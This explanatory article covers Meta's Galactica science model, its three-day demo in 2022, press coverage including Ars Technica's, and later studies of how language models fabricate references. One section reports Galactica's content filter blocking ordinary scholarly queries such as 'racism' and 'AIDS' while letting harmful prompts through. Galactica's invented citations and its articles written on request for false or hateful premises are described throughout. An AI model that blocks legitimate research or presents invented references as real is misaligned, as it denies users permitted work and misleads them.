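# Ars Technica's Coverage of Meta's Galactica Science Model and Its Withdrawal in November 2022

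## Galactica and its three days online

In November 2022 the technology news site Ars Technica reported on Galactica, a language model for science that Meta had opened to the public on 15 November and taken offline on 17 November. In between, scientists tested it on subjects they knew and posted the false papers and encyclopedia articles it produced, which had the confident tone of real ones. JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues (2022) describe the Ars article in *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, a piece for the newspaper run by Wikipedia's editors, and call it a "scathing review". The episode left open why a model trained on scientific papers makes papers up, and who is accountable for releasing such a model to the public.

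A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given an opening, the model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. JPxG and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins "The reason Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada is because". A model will continue the text and explain the invasion without checking whether it happened. Galactica's developers chose to see how far they could get without retrieval, a separate technique that involves looking up stored documents and answering from them.

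A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Galactica was a base model, meaning that it had completed its main training but had not yet been tuned to follow instructions or decline requests. A year later, Ross Taylor, the first author of the Galactica paper, wrote in a comment that the team had released a demo of "a base model without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

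### What Meta built

The Papers with Code team at Meta AI, eight people by Taylor's count, developed Galactica. The team's website links machine-learning papers to their code. Their paper, *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), starts from the complaint that scientists cannot keep up with their own literature. In May 2022, the preprint server arXiv received an average of 516 new papers a day. Search engines help people find papers, but somebody still has to read them and write the review article or encyclopedia entry. Taylor and colleagues proposed that a language model could write those and would become the next way people access scientific knowledge.

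Meta's team trained five models, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, on 106 billion tokens of text. About 48 million papers supplied 83% of it. Most of the rest was computer code, reference works and scientific databases, and only 1% came from a filtered crawl of the web. Researchers call this a curated corpus, meaning training text chosen for quality instead of collected from the web at large. It was small for its day (GPT-3 and PaLM, general models from OpenAI and Google, had corpora of 300 billion tokens or more), and the team made up for that by training on it a little over four times. They also put markers called citation tokens around references in the training text so that a user could prompt the model to supply one.

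The approach worked well on the team's own tests. When asked to write out well-known equations from their names, the largest Galactica model got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for the version of GPT-3 available at the time.

### The demo and how Meta advertised it

The demo was a web page with a text box that anyone could use. It produced scientific text, including literature reviews, wiki articles, lecture notes and short answers (Dataconomy, 2022). According to Social Media Today, users could keep expanding a piece into a full research paper with references and formulas. Papers with Code said in its launch tweet that Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems, write scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins.

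Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, described Galactica in two ways that are hard to reconcile. On launch day he tweeted that a user could type in a text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The tweet appears in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Dataconomy also quotes him as writing that the tool "is to paper writing as driving assistance is to driving", and that it would not write papers automatically. This second description suggests something closer to predictive text for a researcher who already knows what the paper should say and would notice a wrong suggestion.

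Every result on Galactica's site came with a warning that outputs might be unreliable and that language models are "prone to hallucinate text". To hallucinate is to present false output as fact, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. Elsewhere, the site warned that text could look authentic and confident and still be "subtly wrong in important ways".

### Tuesday to Thursday

Papers with Code announced Galactica on Tuesday 15 November 2022, and critical posts appeared within hours. By the morning of Thursday 17 November, mathematicians were sharing examples of its output on a chat forum for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, according to the forum log *Galactica* (Xu, Ebner and colleagues, 2022). Vice reported that the model was taken offline early that day.

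Accounts differ on how long the demo was online. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* says Meta paused it "only two days" after launch. VentureBeat (2023) says it survived "only three days" and ended on 17 November. Both are right, because the takedown came two days after the launch, so the demo was online on three calendar days. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Meta Took Down its ‘Hallucinating’ AI Model Galactica?* says the announcement came on a Wednesday, but the date on the launch tweet rules that out.

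### False statements in answer to ordinary questions

The complaints about Galactica during those three days concerned three separate failures, though the coverage tends to mix them together. Fixing one would have done little for the others. The most common was that Galactica gave false answers to reasonable questions.

On launch day, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked Galactica for two wiki articles, and he reported the results in *Experiment with GALACTICA* (2022). He asked for the first article to cover the experiment to determine the gravitational constant. Galactica instead described Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested general relativity, and warned readers not to confuse the experiment it was describing with Gravity Probe B. It also described the physicist Leonard Schiff as a Princeton graduate student in 1960 who received his doctorate in 1962,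 but Schiff had received his doctorate from M.I.T. in 1937. The second article, on the transit of Venus across the face of the sun, began with a correct definition. It then listed supposed transits, many of them in consecutive years, although at most two occur in a century. It gave 1882 as the date of the last known transit, just above a caption for a picture of the 2004 transit.

Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica about topics he knew from his own research. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote on Twitter. AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* reports that when Black asked about estimating realistic 3D human avatars in clothing from a single image or video, Galactica offered a non-existent paper and code repository, which it attributed to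 Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta's Reality Labs. It also credited Thiemo Alldieck of Google with a non-existent paper and supplied an abstract for it.

Black worried that someone would copy the reference into a real submission, other papers would copy it from there, and Pumarola and Alldieck would be cited for work they never did. He warned that this "could usher in an era of deep scientific fakes", and thought a notice about hallucination would not prevent it, since the notice would not be copied along with the text.

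Aaron Snoswell and Jean Burgess (2022) describe a similar test in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article for The Conversation. They asked Galactica to explain technical concepts from their own fields. It used the right vocabulary but got the details wrong; for example, it mixed up related but different algorithms. They concluded that if only an expert can tell that an explanation is wrong, the tool is no use for explaining things to anyone else.

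Some of the false answers that mathematicians collected from Galactica looked close to the truth. Asked for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, it produced tidy code claiming that, for an odd prime *p*, if *p* divides *a*^*p* + *b*^*p* − *c*^*p*, then *p* divides *a*, *b* or *c*. Fermat's theorem is instead about when that expression can equal zero, and Galactica's claim is false. If *p* = 3, *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the expression equals −6, which is divisible by 3, but none of *a*, *b* and *c* is. Other answers were far from the truth. Galactica described the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a well-known project to check a hard modern theorem by computer, as a 2007 video game for the Xbox 360.

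It is harder to say how often Galactica was wrong, because nobody sampled its answers systematically during those three days and people tend to post the worst errors. Julian Togelius, who also works at New York University, said its summaries of his research ranged from "hilariously wrong to actually mostly correct". Tariq Desai, head of data science at the company ExploreAI, got invented citations in a literature review on whether HIV causes AIDS, but found the model useful for exploring mathematics. A commenter on Gelman's blog posted an unedited Galactica article on word embeddings, a standard technique in language processing, and it is broadly sound. These mixed results fit what the developers wrote in the model card, the information sheet they published with the weights. In the card, as reproduced in Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, they wrote that a high-quality corpus does not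 prevent hallucination, "especially for less popular and less cited scientific concepts", which are what specialists were asking about when they tested the model on their own specialities.

### Offensive and dangerous text on request

Tristan Greene, a reporter for The Next Web, deliberately sought harmful output from Galactica. He asked for research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass and got them, along with wiki entries praising suicide and being white, and articles in favour of antisemitism. One of the glass papers described crushed glass as a source of dietary silicon, good for bone and connective tissue. A review article described studies in which pigs fed on it had gained weight and died less often. Dietary silicon is a real research subject, and Greene's point was that a false claim is easier to believe when it is combined with a true one.

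Unlike in the cases Davis and Black reported, the falsehood here was already in the prompt, as with Nixon and Canada. The model, like any base model, had not been trained to refuse requests, and it continued from the false premise.

But not all of the offensive output came from testers trying to provoke it. Gizmodo describes a user who asked about linguistic prejudice, a normal topic in linguistics, and got an answer claiming that Black people "don't have a language of their own".

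Before releasing Galactica, Taylor and colleagues at Meta tested it for toxicity and reported that it was much less toxic than comparable models. For the main test, they took 5,000 opening phrases from a standard collection, had the model write 25 continuations of each, 20 tokens long, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. This is a reasonable measure of whether a model drifts into abuse unprompted, but it has little bearing on what happens when a user asks for a whole article on why antisemitism is good. A classifier built to catch abusive language may well pass such an article if it is calm and well referenced.

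### A filter that blocked legitimate subjects

The demo's one safeguard, a content filter, failed by blocking subjects with large scholarly literatures. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" all returned nothing. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* quotes the message that appeared for the last two, which began "Sorry, your query didn't pass our content filters" and included a reminder that this was a scientific language model.

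Meta did not explain how the filter worked. The reports suggest that it matched words in the query, inconsistently, and ignored both the user's intent and the model's output. Agnew's query on AIDS failed, but Desai's request for a review on whether HIV causes AIDS went through and returned falsehoods. Greene's requests also went through. The filter could therefore return an error message to a student looking for research on racism while allowing a request for a paper recommending crushed glass.

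### The pause

Meta announced the end of the demo through the Papers with Code account. The company thanked people for trying it and for their feedback, said it had "paused the demo for now", and added that the models remained available to researchers who wanted to study them or reproduce the paper's results. LeCun was less gracious in his own tweet, in which he complained of misuse.

In his blog post, Gelman said he was puzzled that Meta had paused the demo while the models stayed available. The demo was a website, which Meta switched off, and the models were separate files. The weights stayed on GitHub, where one of the mathematicians found them on 19 November, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a licence that forbids commercial use. The writer of AI Weirdness, a blog about the mistakes of machine-learning systems, had missed the demo and ran one of the smaller versions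 from Hugging Face. Others had asked the model how many giraffes there are in a mitochondrion, and it answered 1. In July 2026 the largest version was still on Hugging Face, with about 700 downloads in the previous month.

The pause shut out casual visitors, since the 120-billion-parameter model needs a server full of data-centre chips, though the smallest version fits on a laptop. But the content filter and the warning under each result were part of the website, so anyone who downloaded the weights got Galactica without them.

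## What Ars Technica reported

Ars Technica is a technology news site owned by the magazine publisher Condé Nast. Benj Edwards covered artificial intelligence and the history of technology there until early 2026. On 18 November 2022, the day after Meta closed the demo, the site ran his article on Galactica under the headline "New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled". This account relies on other publications that quoted or described the article, and they cover its opening much better than the rest.

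### The article as others quoted it

Hot Air (2022), a conservative American commentary site, has the longest extract, having reprinted the article's opening three days later. Edwards wrote that Meta meant Galactica to speed up scientific writing, but that "adversarial users running tests found it could also generate realistic nonsense". Citing MIT Technology Review, he reported that Meta had withdrawn the demo after days of ethical criticism. He briefly explained how language models work and warned that they can write convincing documents full of falsehoods and harmful stereotypes. He added that some critics call them "stochastic parrots" because they produce text without understanding it.

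JPxG and colleagues called the article a "scathing review" and said it noted several problems with the demo. They followed its sources to Tristan Greene's posts about crushed glass. But the extract in Hot Air reads like an ordinary news item about other people's tests, not a scathing review, and it contains no example to support the word "racist" in the headline. Harsher material may have come later in the article, or the headline may have influenced how the Wikipedia writers remembered it. Neither publication records whether Edwards offered his own conclusion about Galactica, or what it was.

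The phrase "adversarial users" fits only some of the users. Greene was trying to get bad output from the model, but Ernest Davis, who asked for an article on measuring the gravitational constant, and Michael Black, who asked about his own research, were not. Someone who read only the opening could have concluded that Galactica failed when people tried to break it, which is close to what Yann LeCun said in Meta's defence.

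Hot Air's commentary shows how easily readers could miss Edwards's explanation of how the model worked. Its writer thought the training documents could well have included entries on the benefits of suicide, and wrote of the crushed-glass papers, "I'd like to see the original paper that came from." There need not have been an original paper, which readers might have inferred from Edwards's explanation a few paragraphs earlier.

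Scholars seem to have made little use of the article. One search of arXiv and one of PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, found no paper that cites it, though two searches could easily miss one. *Common errors in Generative AI systems used for knowledge extraction* (2024), a paper about climate information, relies on MIT Technology Review instead and dates that magazine's report to November 2023, a year late. The paper identifies Galactica's main problem as an inability to tell truth from falsehood. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica’s dis-assemblage*, attribute the withdrawal to hallucination or disappointing performance.

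Later accounts mention the racism cited in the Ars headline. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) discusses Galactica under bias and compares it to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and sexist abuse from internet trolls in 2016. The comparison is poor because Tay learned from the people who talked to it, whereas Galactica had finished its training before its public release. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, mentions both "racist remarks and dangerous misinformation" in the summary for its incident database entry, *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022). The summary is labelled as AI-written.

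### How other outlets told the story

Vice led with Galactica's invented references and the subjects its filter blocked, including racism. The demo would also write racist text, as Ars complained in its headline. Vice put Galactica in a series of Meta releases. Three months earlier, the company had released BlenderBot, a chatbot that made "offensive and untrue" statements. It had also released OPT-175B, a language model that its own researchers admitted had a "high propensity" for racism and bias.

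In MIT Technology Review, Will Douglas Heaven focused more on Meta than on Galactica's output. Andrew Gelman quoted him at length in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism*. Heaven wrote of Meta's "hubris" and argued that large technology companies, including Google, had a blind spot about language models. A large body of research had already described the models' tendency to repeat prejudice and assert falsehoods, so by his account Meta had ignored a known problem.

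The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) took its theme from a warning by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, that Galactica, if nobody stopped it, would be the "tipping point in a gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation". The linguist Emily Bender objected on more basic grounds that a language model has no access to truth, only to information about how word forms are distributed in its training data. A day later, The Decoder added an update that disputed some of this. It noted that similarly powerful models were already freely available and that the predicted flood of fake news did not seem to have arrived. It also argued that if Meta abandoned Galactica, researchers might use general models that were even less accurate.

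Most of this coverage drew on tests other people had run. Vice used posts by Black and Willie Agnew, along with Meta's statement. AI Business and The Decoder also used experts' posts, and Gizmodo drew on CNET, The Daily Beast and what users had shared. The passages Gelman quoted from Heaven's article refer to results that scientists and other users had found. The exceptions were smaller or more specialised publications. Aaron Snoswell and Jean Burgess questioned Galactica about their own fields for The Conversation. JPxG and colleagues asked it for an article about their newspaper and got a fluent one claiming the paper had started out in print. They did not save a copy because they did not expect the demo to vanish. AI Weirdness tested a smaller version afterwards but could not be sure it was as good as the one Meta had shown.

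Because of this borrowing, the number of articles is a poor measure of the amount of evidence. Black's posts appear in Vice, AI Business, The Decoder and Hot Air, and Heaven's article linked to them. Another often-repeated example was an encyclopedia article about a Soviet bear named Bars that supposedly flew on Sputnik 2, which actually carried the dog Laika. Noor Al-Sibai, in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*, traced it to a post by the AI researcher David Chapman, who had linked to a discussion thread where someone else had produced it. Heaven's article also mentioned bears in space.

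### What shared examples can establish

A genuine screenshot of an invented reference proves that the model can invent references, but not how often it does. Suppose people made 10,000 requests during the demo. If 5% of the answers were bad, there were 500 bad answers to post, and if half were bad, there were 5,000. Either number would have been far more than enough to fill the week's news, and a reader who saw a dozen of the worst answers could not have told which rate was correct. A commenter under Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* asked whether Galactica had worked in the majority of cases and added, "Does anyone know?"

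Two of the critics gave something like a rate. Black wrote that Galactica was wrong or biased "in all cases", which is much stronger evidence than a single screenshot because it accounts for any successes he might have left out. But Vice, AI Business and The Decoder all quoted him without giving the number of questions, and he had chosen topics from his own field. Marcus judged that 85% of the information in a Galactica article about him was false, but a rate from one article about one person is weak evidence of how accurate an article on, for instance, photosynthesis would be.

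Favourable evidence has the same weakness. Dataconomy's writers were "particularly amazed by the speed" of the demo and praised its ability to produce references, formulas and proofs in seconds. A user can see that speed immediately but needs longer to check whether the proofs are valid.

To measure how often a model fabricates, someone has to choose the questions before seeing the answers and then check every answer. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), which cites Galactica's shutdown as a sign of how seriously people take fabrication, describes such a test. The researchers asked two later models for 20 influential articles each on 25 psychology topics, some broad and some very narrow, which gave them 1,000 references to check.

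In the comments under Gelman's post, LeCun raised a different objection to the evidence, writing that most of the criticism came from people who had never tried Galactica and had only read the negative tweets. Gelman agreed that such piling on was annoying, whether the verdict was positive or negative, and suggested that people say whether they had used the tool. LeCun also objected to prompts like Greene's, and Ross Taylor later complained that journalists had queried the model outside its domain. Gelman thought such prompts were fair tests, since other people might well want to produce antisemitic articles in bulk. He seems right, because Greene's examples show what Galactica would write for someone who wanted a false paper, and such a person can keep trying until one comes out well. The examples don't show how it treated honest questions.

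Readers did not need an error rate to judge a tool that LeCun had advertised as able to generate a whole paper, because small error rates add up over a paper's many references. If each reference had a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a paper with 30 of them would have about a 79% chance of containing at least one fake. At 1%, the chance would still be about 26%. The author would not know which reference was fake, so they would have to check all 30. Snoswell and Burgess make a similar argument against explanations that only an expert can check.

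This reply is effective against the advertisement, which the examples were enough to discredit. It is less effective against LeCun's more modest comparison with driving assistance. For that comparison, the error rate matters a good deal, because it determines whether checking the suggestions takes longer than writing without them. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University whom Gizmodo quoted, imagined that a system like Galactica had desirable uses despite its flaws, and thought Meta should have done serious user studies first. The larger claim, that Galactica endangered science, was a forecast about how thousands of people would use it. Screenshots could show that the danger was possible, but not how large it was.

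### Prism and the flood of weak papers

Edwards returned to AI-written science in January 2026, when OpenAI released Prism, a free online workspace for writing papers. According to Techdirt's *OpenAI’s New Scientific Writing And Collaboration Workspace ‘Prism’ Raises Fears*, Prism puts GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's most advanced model for mathematics and science, inside an editor for LaTeX, the typesetting system many scientists use. The model has access to the whole manuscript, including equations and references. It can search for related papers and revise the text to reflect them, rework equations, and turn a photograph of a whiteboard diagram into LaTeX code. Users can also make simple edits by voice.

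Meta had promised much of this for Galactica, but Prism, unlike Galactica, can look papers up, so researchers had a different worry. In the passage Techdirt quotes, Edwards reported that they feared Prism would "accelerate the already overwhelming flood of low-quality papers into scientific journals". A paper can have real references and still not be worth a reviewer's time. In the longer extract in Freezenet's *AI Slop is Flooding the Scientific Community*, Edwards described Prism as a writing and formatting tool, not a system for doing research, though he thought OpenAI's broader pitch blurred the line.

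He had better evidence for this fear than anyone had in 2022. The Freezenet extract cites a December 2025 study in the journal Science, which found that researchers who used language models to write papers increased their output by 30 to 50%, depending on the field. Among papers in complex language, those probably written with AI were less likely to be accepted than those written without it. Elaborate prose used to be a rough sign of careful work, but reviewers apparently found that it now hid weak science. The study measured the trend that worried people, but it predates Prism, so it can't show that Prism made anything worse.

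Critics also still used single striking examples. Raphael Wimmer, a University of Regensburg researcher who studies how people use computers, had Prism write up an experiment he had never performed. It took 54 seconds, according to an article by Elizabeth Gibney quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). One example is enough to support Wimmer's point, which was only that this could be done with little effort.

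Some publishers and conferences had begun to respond. According to Techdirt, the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning meeting, rejects papers without review if their authors used a language model extensively and did not disclose it. The organisers treat invented references as a breach of their ethics code by the paper's authors. Reviewers who post false claims or invented references can have their own submissions rejected.

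A few weeks after the Prism article, Edwards himself published quotations that an AI tool had made up. On 13 February 2026 Ars ran a story by him and a colleague about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected an AI agent's code and then found that the agent had published an attack on him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said some of the words attributed to him. Ars retracted the story two days later, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026). Edwards took full responsibility. He explained that he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried to use an AI tool to pull exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. When it refused, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases that he did not check against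 the original. Ars then dismissed him, according to Maggie Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

Fisher said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. The same accident could not have happened with the Galactica article, which appeared twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

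## How Galactica invented references, and whether models still do

ChatGPT gave Benj Edwards sentences that looked like quotations from Scott Shambaugh's blog but weren't. Galactica produced false references in much the same way. In both cases, the user wanted something looked up, and the model wrote something that resembled it.

### Writing a title piece by piece

Taylor and colleagues prepared training text in which each pair of citation tokens enclosed a paper's title and an author's surname, for example "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter". To get a citation, a user could end a sentence with the opening token and let the model continue.

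The model then writes a title the way it writes anything else, one token at a time. If the corpus cites a paper thousands of times in similar sentences, one token is far more likely than the others at every step, and the model reproduces the exact title. If the corpus mentions the paper only once, several words may be about equally likely. The model picks one, the next word has to fit that choice, and the result can be a fluent title that nobody has ever used. The model then adds a surname, probably that of someone who works in the field, which would explain how Albert Pumarola got credit for a paper he never wrote. The model never checks a list of papers. Because a reference followed every opening marker in the training text, it also had no examples of leaving the space blank.

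The team also tried labelling each paper with a code of letters and digits instead of its title. They trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters each way and asked it for the papers behind 1,705 machine-learning methods. The results depended heavily on how often the data mentioned the paper:

| Mentions of the paper | Titles: correct | Titles: invented | Codes: correct | Codes: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
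| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 38.8% | 3.0% |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 63.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |

In the remaining cases the model named a real paper, but the wrong one. Using titles instead of codes helped most with obscure papers, probably because a title's words, unlike an arbitrary code, relate to the paper's subject. But that also lets a model invent a title that fits the subject. Taylor and colleagues chose titles because they were more accurate, and noted that smaller models were more likely to invent them. For the papers specialists were likely to ask about, the mid-sized model invented a title about four times as often as it found the right one.

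### More accurate and more inventive

The team's main test of citation used 1,869 passages from papers held back from training. Each passage stopped where the original had a reference, and the model had to supply it. The largest Galactica model named the right paper 36.6% of the time. The best retrieval system, which the team had tuned on 10 million examples, did so 8.2% of the time.

Taylor and colleagues took this as evidence that language models could become a better way to explore the literature than search. The accuracy scores gave their view some support, since Galactica produced over four times as many correct references as the retrieval system. But a retrieval system can return only papers in its index, so all of its roughly 1,716 wrong answers were real papers. Galactica's 1,185 or so wrong answers could be real papers or inventions, and the accuracy score counts both as wrong. If,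 say, a third of them were inventions, Galactica would have produced about 395 fake references.

One of the paper's examples shows why a reader would struggle to tell real references from invented ones. The passage already cited Bach's "On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions", and Galactica generated another Bach title, "On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms", as the next reference. That paper exists, but a made-up title on the same pattern would look just as convincing.

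### What the curated corpus did

Meta's team hoped that carefully selecting the training text would make a better model, and on many tests it seemed to. Galactica scored 77.6% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, above the previous best of 72.2%. On 57 mostly non-scientific tasks it averaged 48.7%, compared with 43.4% for OPT, Meta's larger general model. But the team had also added practice questions to the training text, including some from PubMedQA's training set, and did not separate the effect of these questions from that of the selected text.

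Galactica's gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, which uses 817 questions on subjects such as health and law to measure how often models repeat falsehoods that people believe. The largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT. Taylor and colleagues sensibly concluded that bad data could not be the only reason models do poorly on the test.

CrowS-Pairs tests for stereotyping with 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 is ideal. Galactica scored 60.5, better than GPT-3's 67.2, though it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on age and sexual orientation.

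Neither result is much evidence about the demo, because both tests record which prewritten sentences the model favours, whereas visitors to the demo asked for whole articles. An average also hides the requests on which a model does worst, and those were the ones people posted. More fundamentally, curation can remove falsehoods that a model might copy, but Galactica assembled its fake references from words and names that were legitimate in their original sources.

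The paper left the two most obvious remedies to future work: retrieval for fine-grained facts, and some way of verifying that the output was correct, which the team called "critical for production applications". They also wrote that the model still favoured popular papers when citing and "likely requires augmentation" before production use.

### Why clean data is not enough

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, shows that a base model will produce errors even if its training text contains none. Galactica's curated corpus therefore could not have solved the problem. The paper starts from the idea that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one.

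Suppose we divide all plausible statements into a valid set *V* and a set of errors *E*. We then make a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

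error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. So if the model misjudges 10% of the test statements, roughly 20% or more of what it writes will be wrong.

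Models spell easily because spelling has patterns they can learn, but no pattern would tell them a stranger's birthday. References are somewhere in between, since a title's wording shows what a paper would be about but not whether anyone wrote it.

The paper gives a simpler rule for facts with no pattern. A base model's error rate on them should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Galactica's table is consistent with this, since the rate of invention falls from 54.5% to zero as mentions increase, but it isn't a direct test of the theorem because titles are partly guessable.

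The result doesn't make fabrication inevitable, since a program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate. Further training can move a base model toward that behavior, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. Under that scoring, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer, so developers who train for high scores end up training models to guess.

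The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Developers might not accept the lower headline scores that would result. The paper's example of the problem resembles Galactica's invented references. When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three chatbots gave three plausible titles, all wrong.

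### Current models working from memory

Models still invent references when they cannot look them up. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like Galactica's. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed a reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They searched four bibliographic indexes for each title. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes contained. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

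Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, invented 98.4% of its references. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, mostly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. Most users would surely prefer a refusal to a fake reference, but the kind of benchmark Kalai and colleagues criticise would give both the same score.

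References to real papers could also contain errors, usually invented co-authors listed after a correct first author. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

These rates may overstate the problem for ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. The test also included no model newer than May 2026.

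*Citing Less Critically* (2026) gives a lower figure from a much larger exercise, in which six models filled 63,944 gaps in scientific text. About 70% of the references from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 matched a real work in a bibliographic database. The researchers then used another model, with web search, to check 100 of the unmatched titles. It classified 28 as pure inventions and 51 as real works with inaccurate titles. This implies that about 8% of GPT-5.1's references were invented outright, or about 23% including those with inaccurate titles. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, the same calculation gives about 44% invented outright. Much of the disagreement between studies may be due to whether they count inaccurate titles as inventions.

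The task affects how often references are invented as much as the model does. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the researchers Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-4 had invented 18% of the references in short literature reviews, and GPT-3.5 55%. The higher figure of 35.3% for 2026 models doesn't show that fabrication has got worse since GPT-4, because those models had to find a paper that fit a particular gap, while a model writing a review can cite famous papers.

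Users may be worse off in one respect. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares older and newer versions of several Chinese models, all without internet access, and finds that the newer ones cite far more, so each answer contains more fake references. The paper conjectures that developers trained the newer models with search tools and rewarded them for citing what they found, so the models keep citing even without the tools.

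### Models that can search

Retrieval greatly reduces invented references. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), 98.5% of the sources that GPT-5 cited came from its search results, compared with 92.7% for the older GPT-4o. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared the medical advice that models gave. All 47 references from OpenEvidence, a service that answers from medical literature, were verifiable, while DeepSeek, a general chatbot, invented 13 of its 39. The second study's samples are small and cover one narrow subject, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

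Search doesn't eliminate the problem, because the model still writes the reference itself. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped systems. Between 3% and 13% led nowhere and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which suggests that they never existed, though the archive is incomplete and a few may have been real. The overall rate was 10.7% for agents that search in many steps and write long reports, compared with 4.8% for models that search once, but Google's agent accounted for nearly all of that gap.

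The same researchers then gave three models an 83-line program that tests whether an address works. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. Taylor and colleagues had put off this sort of verification. The program only checks that a page exists, and a smaller model that had it kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged.

A system that retrieves real papers can still miss most of the ones that matter. *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for papers and then writes a review from their abstracts. Making the model follow a plan of which paper to cite where reduced invented references by 18 to 26%. But at best, the top 100 search results contained under 10% of the papers that the human authors had cited.

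### Invented references in print

Michael Black warned that fake references would pass from Galactica into real papers and from those into others. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, but researchers have since found a rising number of invented references in the scientific literature.

The most cautious count comes from an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz and published in The Lancet. It found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of the papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented.

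In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references from three preprint servers and a sample of published biomedical papers. Some real references don't match any database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. They estimate that these collections had 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. By August of that year, they put the rate at 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical papers and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law.

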